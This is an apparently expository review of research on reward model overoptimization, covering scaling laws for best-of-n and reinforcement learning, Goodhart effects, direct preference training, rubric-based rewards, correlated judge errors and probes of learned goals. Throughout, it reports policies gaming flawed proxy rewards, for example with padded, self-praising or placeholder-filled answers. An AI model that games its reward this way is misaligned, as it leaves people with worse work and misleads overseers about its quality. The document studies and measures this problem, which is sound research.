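Gao and colleagues chose the formulas to fit their data, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence. For best-of-n, there is stronger evidence. They chose the formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores.

The invented example shows why this test is hard. At n = 1,000 the gold score has barely started to fall, and many other curves would fit about as well up to that point. By n = 60,000 the score is a third below its peak. Gao and colleagues also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from low KL divergences to higher ones, but they had already seen the data at higher divergences when they chose the formula.

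They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. These scores grow roughly in proportion to d, but extrapolating a straight line predicted them poorly. The laws therefore predict the gold score better than they predict the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the average true reward has exactly one turning point as n grows. Depending on how the proxy relates to the true reward, the average can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

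### What moves the peak

Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and approximately logarithmically with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size and let only β vary. They could therefore estimate in advance how much a larger proxy would raise the peak gold score.

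More training data helped too, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing, which gives a prediction error of log 2, or about 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the error to 0.686, and training on them four times reduced it only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

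Gao and colleagues suspected that a proxy's prediction error on new comparisons might determine how well it withstands optimization, whether that error comes from the proxy's size or its training data. They found weak evidence for this. If they are right, developers could compare proxies without optimizing against each one.

The policy's size had little effect on overoptimization, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison involved only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy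 deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

In the invented examples, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and reinforcement learning at 55. This roughly fourteenfold difference does not measure the methods' relative safety or how hard each one optimizes. Best-of-n would have to choose from more than 10²⁴ answers to reach 55 nats.

Best-of-n picks from answers sampled from the initial policy, so its KL divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

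Some of this movement has nothing to do with the reward. If a policy drifts toward British spelling during training and neither reward model's score depends on spelling, the KL divergence increases but both scores stay the same. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can transform a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence. The measure is useful for tracking one method at different strengths, because each method seems to add KL divergence unrelated to the reward in a consistent way.

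Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative, since both methods are designed to increase it. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score.

Even within best-of-n, the usual KL figures are approximate. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit on the KL divergence. If a model can give only two answers and gives them equally often, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula is close when the n answers are unlikely to include duplicates, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs of text but not for one-word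 answers.

### A penalty that works like stopping early

Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting KL penalties of various sizes from the reward, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. For example, a policy kept at 20 nats by a penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without a penalty and stopped at 20 nats.

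At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. A developer who saw only the proxy score would wrongly conclude that the penalty had improved the answers. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

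### What noise can and cannot explain

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The simplest way for this to happen is *regressional Goodhart*. Suppose the proxy score of an answer is its gold score X plus some random noise Z that has nothing to do with quality. Answers with very high proxy scores will tend to be good, but they will also tend to be lucky. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x̂ is

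E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Here E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. If the averages are 0, the gold variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. An answer with a proxy score of 1 then has an expected gold score of 0.8, and one with a proxy score of 3 has 2.4. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.2 to 0.6, but the second answer is still expected to be much better than the first. A higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, however hard one optimizes.

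The gold score fell in the experiments, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. Either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy makes systematic mistakes.

The result can be very different if the reward model's errors have a different distribution. Suppose it mistakenly gives one answer in 10,000 a huge bonus, sometimes 50 points and sometimes 500, regardless of the answer's quality. The highest-scoring of 10 answers will usually be a good one, but the highest-scoring of 100,000 will almost always be the one with the largest bonus, and its quality will be average. As the number of answers grows, the gold score rises at first and then returns to where it started, even though the errors are random.

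Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. If the errors are independent of quality and large ones are rare enough ("light-tailed"), the true quality can keep rising without limit. If very large errors are too common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the initial model. A KL penalty does not rule out these policies, because a policy that only occasionally produces outputs with extreme errors can stay very close to the initial one.

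To see whether light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors are more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to many texts. For text written by a chat model, one reward model's scores were close to a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore not the most likely explanation for overoptimization of reward models like these, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may be different. They also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

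Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors that depend on the kind of answer. Suppose that longer answers were better in all the comparisons a proxy learned from. The proxy may learn that longer is always better, which works until optimization produces answers longer than any in its training data. This is called *extremal Goodhart*, and it results from distribution shift. It can push the gold score below its starting point. If the errors were independent noise, selecting for high proxy scores couldn't make answers worse than average, because a good answer would always need less luck than a bad one to reach a given proxy score.

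Gao and colleagues associate regressional Goodhart with α and extremal Goodhart with β. This suggests that extremal Goodhart can be reduced by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and training a new proxy on them. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and the coefficients stay the same, their formula predicts a final gold score that is β · d · log k higher than with a single stage. The gain from each added stage shrinks, from 0.69βd for the second to 0.29βd for the fourth.

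They had not tested this prediction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations with a gold model in which overoptimization shrank from one round to the next and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Both the decrease and the diminishing returns agree with the formula, but the formula has no point at which improvement stops.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

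Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms*, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Relative to the initial model, they make the preferred answer in each pair more probable compared with the rejected one. The policy then has an implicit reward for every answer y,

r(y) = c · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

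where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the initial one and c is a constant. A smaller c lets the policy move further from its starting point.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization happens even when there is no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar algorithms, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of c. Instead of using a gold score, they had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with the ones in the dataset, and recorded how often GPT-4 chose the model's.

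As the KL divergence increased, the win rates generally rose and then fell. Many runs did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none.

The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the kind they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data are good evidence of a peak, but they aren't enough to tell which formula is right for direct alignment.

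Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C, that are equally likely at first. The data contain two comparisons of A with B, and each answer wins once. A policy that gives A and B half the probability each satisfies the DPO objective. In the limit, a policy that always answers C satisfies it equally well, because no comparison includes C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so training can shift probability to answers that nobody has judged. This happened when the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison in a toy environment.

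The problem resembles the game levels where the coin was always at the right, so the training data fit both "get the coin" and "go right". In direct alignment, however, the ambiguity is in the reward. The policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, given the KL penalty, so the decline doesn't show that it learned something other than that reward.

Overoptimization may not show up in ordinary checks, such as how often the implicit reward picks the preferred answer in a pair. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and it arose only because larger models did better on both measures.

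Using GPT-4 as the judge also adds another possible cause of the gap. In the original experiment, the gold model labelled the training data, so any gap came from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. Here, people labelled the training data by choosing between summaries, and GPT-4 judged the results. If GPT-4's preferences differ from those people's, the difference will lower the win rate even if training captured the people's preferences perfectly.

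### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL budget, the most a policy may move, and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

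The theory treats optimization as picking one item from a large collection whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply. A policy that may move only K nats from a policy that knows nothing about the values can gain at most σ√(2K). The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they contain no information about any others. The best the policy can do is to find the best of those 2M, and the highest of m draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Allowing for the fact that only a share p of all answers is suitable for any given prompt, the combined limit is

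gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.01. With 3,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 4.1, and with 300,000 it is 8.7. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by less than half. The theory recommends a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which adds about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one can't increase the gain and risks overoptimization.

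To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, optimized against it with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

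This is strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Log M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

The recommendation about the KL budget has less direct support, because the reported fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. No one knows p for a real model, so a developer would still have to find a suitable budget by experiment before using the theory to adjust it for more data. The proof assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. With such a proxy, extra optimization would make the expected gold reward level off but never fall, so the theory does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Aouad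 and colleagues tested the theory by selecting or reweighting existing answers. They did not train any policies, so their tests do not cover Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning results.

### When the judge is too consistent

All these curves depend on the judge that supplies the gold score. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares models trained and evaluated with three kinds of judge: paid human annotators, a varied group of 13 simulated annotators with random errors added to their training labels, and GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. As optimization increased, win rates rose and then fell with the human annotators and the simulated group, but did not fall with the single GPT-4 judge.

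The single GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on individual pairs more often than the varied group did, but its preferences led to the wrong conclusion about overoptimization. For example, they made the best of 1,024 answers look much better than PPO's, while people preferred PPO's.

The researchers think the reason is that GPT-4's judgements are more consistent than human ones. Human annotators disagree with one another and with themselves, and a reward model trained on their choices learns their errors. Individual human judgements differed from the majority about 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for GPT-4's.

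Overoptimization can happen without noisy labels. In the original experiment, the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, and the gold score still fell. The proxies were much smaller than the gold model and had limited data. But if human inconsistency makes proxies worse, real developers may reach the peak with less optimization than in the experiment, where the gold model was perfectly consistent.

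A gold model can also share the proxy's mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of answer, optimization will produce more of it without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues, whose gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, list this among the reasons their results might not transfer to real settings.

Human judges don't entirely solve this problem, because their choices may not match what they want. The experiment leaves out this mismatch, and in a post about the paper, Gao and colleagues say it plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of outer alignment. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved, and a gold model trained on their judgements would probably have given it a high score too.

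## Rubrics and exact answers as the gold standard: what the size of a gap means

A gold reward model gives each answer a single score with no reasons, so it is hard to tell what its disagreement with a proxy consists of. Some newer experiments use a gold measure that is easier to inspect, either a list of criteria (a rubric) or the exact answer to a maths problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models on medical questions that came with about 30 criteria each, such as stating the right age range for a childhood injury. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

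R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

The proxy judge was GPT-4o mini, which is cheap enough to grade every answer during training. Every 20 steps, the model being trained, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,000 new questions from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o mini graded these answers to give the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded them on the same criteria to give the gold score.

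Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Gao and colleagues had measured the same rise and fall with reward models. On a similar science task, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

The gap leaves out the large drop in score between the training questions and the new ones. Late in training, GPT-4o mini scored the model at about 98% on the training questions but no more than 72% on the new ones, because the questions and rubrics changed. Only the further drop from 72% to about 28% comes from the change of judge.

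Because the rubric splits each score into separate decisions, Yang and colleagues could see where the judges disagreed. At step 600, 41.5% of the medical criteria were accepted by GPT-4o mini but rejected by Claude, and 2.5% were accepted by Claude but rejected by GPT-4o mini. The difference, 39 percentage points, is the gap between the two judges' pass rates. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in this gap, so it would have been zero if GPT-4o mini alone had accepted 20% of the criteria and Claude alone had accepted another 20%.

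Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap, because Claude may be too strict or too lenient. If Claude marked every answer 10 points too low, the curve of its scores would be lower but still peak at the same step. A fixed bias therefore can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. A bias that changes with the answers could, as they acknowledge. For example, Claude might be unfairly harsh on the style that the model gradually adopted. But the answers suggest a real decline. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science task all of them reached the length limit.

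### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. For example, a model can satisfy "well-organized" on every question by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria when computing the training reward but always keeps at least three. The 16 answers that GRPO compares for each question are scored on the same subset, and the subset changes at every step. The tests still use the full rubric.

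Dropping half the criteria hardly changed the peak gold score on the medical task, but it raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%. On the science task, it raised that average from 50.4% to 57.4%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

The medical gains are uncertain. A model with 4 billion parameters improved the most, from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1%. Yang and colleagues ran almost every other setting just once. The science result is more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes they tried.

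### Dividing each score by its starting value

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues tested whether a model that stays close to its starting point in one stage of training is less likely to exploit a flawed reward in the next. They first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of the constant c (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), where a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on school maths problems, using the average score from three small reward models as the proxy reward. The gold score was the share of problems for which the model gave exactly the right final number. This measure needs no judge, but it gives full credit to a right number reached by faulty reasoning.

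A reward model's score and a percentage have no common unit. Sahoo and colleagues therefore divided each score by the size of its starting value and defined the gap at step t as

G(t) = proxy(t) / |proxy(0)| − gold(t) / |gold(0)|.

To measure the total damage over a run, they added up G(t) across all steps, counting only the steps where it was positive.

How one expresses the scores can change the gap a great deal. Suppose that during training the proxy score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the gold score falls from 0.4 to 0.3:

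| How the scores are expressed | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Proxy scores doubled | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 added to every proxy score | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Each score divided by its starting value | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 added to every proxy score, then each score divided by its starting value | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Every row has the same model and the same answers, and the proxy ranks those answers in the same order. Dividing by starting values removes the effect of the proxy's scale, since doubling every score also doubles the starting score. But the result still depends on where the proxy's zero is. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, because their training depends only on differences between scores, so 1.05 and 0.52 are equally valid descriptions of the same run.

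The cumulative gaps were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, and the highest was for the model that had stayed closest to its starting point. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that cautious early training leads to more reward hacking later. Their measurements don't support this well. The gap was negative for most of training, and for the least cautious model it reached about −3 million. By their definition, a negative gap means that the proxy score, after division, is the lower of the two, but they interpret it the opposite way, as the proxy overestimating performance. The cumulative gaps include only the stretches where the gap wasn't negative.

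The figure of −3 million probably comes from dividing by almost zero. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero. If a model solved none of the problems in its first test and 36% in a later one, its gold score after division would be about 3 million, and the enormous gap would be a sign of improvement.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Its three results could have come out in increasing order by chance, as three unrelated numbers do one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues also made the second-stage penalty for moving away from the starting point proportional to c, so the runs differed in more than their early training.

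### A gap at the start and a gap that grows

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, advises researchers to report the proxy and gold scores separately, whatever gap they calculate. In the medical experiment, choosing by the gap alone would have meant picking the worse model in two comparisons with ordinary training. In one, Yang and colleagues gave more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differed. The average gap was slightly smaller than with ordinary training (40.2 points against 40.3), but the gold score was lower (27.0% against 28.2%). In the other, they dropped 40% of the criteria, and both the gap and the gold score rose, to 41.3 points and 28.5%.

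Wahi also recommends subtracting the gap that existed before optimization, to separate an evaluator's initial error from the error that optimization added. A proxy that always scores answers 0.3 too high has a gap of 0.3 from the start, but it still ranks every answer correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. In the table, subtracting the starting gap cancels the effect of adding 1 to the proxy scores, but not the effect of doubling them. A gap can therefore widen just because the proxy uses larger units, whereas a falling gold score means a decline on any scale.

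*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by standardizing the scores. It subtracts each evaluator's average on a fixed set of reference answers from that evaluator's scores, then divides by the standard deviation on the same set. Doubling the proxy scores or adding 1 to them then doesn't change the results, but using a different set of reference answers would.

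The researchers found one gap that was there from the start. It was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations larger when the model and its proxy came from the same family, such as Qwen, than when they came from different families. Using the proxy to pick the best of 256 answers barely changed it.

Reinforcement learning added a gap of its own. To measure it, Wang, Du and colleagues calculated

1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score).

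This measure is 0 if both scores rise equally, 1 if only the proxy score rises, and more than 1 if the gold score falls. At the end of training it was between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold score had mostly levelled off by then, so these models had stopped improving but had not become much worse.

Even on a common scale, very different models can get similar scores. A Qwen model scored 0.41 when trained against a Qwen proxy and 0.43 when trained against a Llama proxy. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, the first version invented details 97% of the time and the second 17%. But the second also left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% for the first.

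Researchers also disagree on the sign of the gap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy, so the first row of the table would end at −0.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) subtracts the true reward from the proxy, then averages the absolute differences. If a proxy overrates one answer by 0.5 and underrates another by 0.5, this average is 0.5, while the average of the signed gaps is zero.

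### Errors that both measures share

Gao and colleagues warned that their gold and proxy models might share mistakes. Such mistakes drop out of the gap. Suppose each score is the true quality T plus two errors, one that both measures share (S) and one of its own (P or G):

proxy = T + S + P, and gold = T + S + G.

The gap is P − G, which does not include S. Suppose training makes answers longer and 0.1 worse, and both judges give an undeserved 0.3 for the extra length. Both scores rise by 0.2 and the gap stays the same, so neither the scores nor the gap reveals the decline.

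Something like this may have happened in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created a known flaw by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. After a model was trained with the self-praise bonus, its score on a test of following instructions dropped from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the style that the bonus had encouraged.

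The rubric can be a source of shared error. Yang and colleagues' two judges used the same criteria on the new questions, so the gap between them cannot reveal faults in the answers that the criteria don't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for such faults by having GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare a medical model's answers before and after training. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without them they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, so longer answers had an advantage.

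In the comparison without rubrics, the researchers told the judges to score a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several errors. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it means the result depends partly on which qualities the researchers asked the judges to value.

Using several judges protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known labels. The judges were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts n judges with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

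n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues also found that leading models shared few errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). A gap between a weak proxy and a strong gold judge should therefore reveal most of the proxy's mistakes. With a stronger proxy, the gap may shrink partly because the proxy makes fewer mistakes and partly because it shares a larger fraction of them with the gold judge.

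This complicates another result from Mahmoud and colleagues, who calculated at regular intervals the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel judges rejected. The share is based on yes-or-no decisions, so it does not depend on the units of a score. In the medical runs, it rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Some of that difference could come from errors that GPT-OSS-120B shares with the panel.

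Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's decisions against those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge (GPT-OSS-120B) about 80, and the weak one (GPT-4o mini) about 75. The panel was therefore closer to the experts than the weak judge was, but no closer than the strong one. The answers in this check came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges, so expert marks for answers from late in training would test the panel more directly.

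## Reading a learned goal from activations

A proxy–gold gap is the difference between two scores for a model's outputs, so it cannot show what the network represents internally. In 2023, two research groups looked for learned goals in the activations. One studied a network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes, and the other studied small language models trained on a reward that assigns a known value to each word.

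### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the mouse from Peli's analysis, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly line up with places in the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and identified 11 channels whose high values moved when the cheese moved.

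To test whether the channels affect behaviour, the researchers ran the network on one maze, recorded the values of the 11 channels, and inserted them into the network's computation for another maze. They then checked whether the mouse's most probable move changed at the fork between the cheese and the corner. If the channels matter only because they track the cheese, values copied from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the move. Across 200 mazes, these copies changed the move in 11% of cases, while copies from mazes with the cheese somewhere else changed it in 40%.

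A further comparison used 11 randomly chosen channels as a control. Here the researchers averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the chosen channels. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so they probably carry other information too, or else mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the network. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than one would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

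They then tried to redirect the mouse by changing one of 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5 in channel 55 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen place in the maze. The mouse often went toward that place and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each move on the direct route to a target square. The square's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all 11 channels. Because the score is an average per move, the chance of completing the whole route without a detour is much lower. On a ten-step route with a score of 0.647, it is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked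 better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

### Seeing the cheese and pursuing it

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the channels may only represent where the cheese is, while later parts of the network determine whether the mouse goes there. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would also need to track the cheese's position.

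Another of their experiments supports the modest description. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the mouse was running made it much less likely to choose the cheese at a fork, but adding it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese. A vector from one maze seemed to work in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse was drawn to cheese in general, the cheese's exact position should matter less.

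The CoinRun experiments left open whether an agent that ignores its target has failed to recognize it. The mouse's channels do help answer this question, because they respond to cheese well outside the region where it lay in training. So when the mouse runs to the corner anyway, a complete failure to detect the cheese is unlikely to be the reason.

### Estimating a language model's feedback word by word

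Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how closely a model's activations reflect the feedback it was trained on. They wanted a reward they could check for individual words, so they used VADER, a dictionary in which ten people rated each word's sentiment from −4 to +4. The reward for a text is the sum of its words' average ratings divided by 5, limited to the range −10 to +10. A text whose only rated words are "great" (3.1) and "bad" (−2.5) earns 0.12.

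The experiment had five steps:

1. Use PPO to train three small language models (Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) to continue film reviews in a way that earns this reward.
2. Take the five layers that changed most during training and pass their activations through sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to reconstruct activations from a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers.
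3. Write triples of texts that differ in sentiment, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".
4. Measure the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay", and between those for "awful" and "okay". Put a minus sign in front of the second distance, and rescale both to the range of the reward.
5. Train a linear probe to predict these signed distances from the activations, and compare its predictions with the VADER ratings.

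The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists rank every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also counted how often the probe's prediction had the same sign as the rating:

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Correct sign, positive words | Correct sign, negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
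| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Probe with random weights | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

For Pythia-160m, a tau of 0.093 means that, ignoring ties, only about 55% of pairs are in the same order in both lists, although Marks and colleagues describe the correlation as high. The small p-value is evidence that the correlation isn't zero, but it doesn't show that the correlation is strong.

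The sign accuracies and tau values are also hard to reconcile. If half the words were positive and half negative, the sign accuracies for Pythia-160m would imply a tau of at least about 0.25, even if the probe ranked the words within each half at random. A very uneven mix of positive and negative words could explain the difference, and the researchers say the probe's training data were highly imbalanced.

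A low correlation could mean that the model failed to learn the finer differences between words, or that the probe failed to detect them. Marks and colleagues suggest both explanations. In support of the first, they found that the probe was less accurate for words that the trained model rarely used.

They also trained these models and the larger Gemma-2b with DPO, once to be helpful and harmless and once to be toxic. The probes here only had to classify texts as positive or negative, and were right at least 99.8% of the time.

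### The minus sign comes from the experimenter

A distance is never negative, so the activations alone can't show whether a model favours "great" or "awful". The researchers supplied that information by putting a minus sign on the second distance.

If the activations for "great" are 2 units from those for "okay", and the activations for "awful" are 2.5 units away, the labels are +2 and −2.5. A model that had learned the reverse preference, and tried to write negative reviews, would get the same labels if its distances were the same. The probe would then learn to give "great" a positive score, and comparing the probe with VADER would suggest that the model had learned the reward correctly.

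The near-perfect accuracy on the simpler tasks has the same weakness. Reversing every label and retraining the probe changes the sign of its weights but not its accuracy. The toxicity task rewarded toxic answers, so its labels were reversed for the same kind of text, and the probes did about as well. Their accuracy shows that the two kinds of text produce different activations, but not which kind the model learned to prefer.

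The size of a distance can still be informative, because it will be small if a model treats "precious" almost like a neutral word. The design might therefore reveal that a model has missed a distinction, but not that it has learned the distinction backwards. Marks and colleagues use "precious" to illustrate a divergence between what a model learned and the true feedback. The probe for GPT-Neo-125m gave the word a score of −0.81, although its VADER rating is 2.7. But under their labelling rule a positive word always gets a positive label, so the score is more likely a probe error than a sign that the model had learned to avoid the word.

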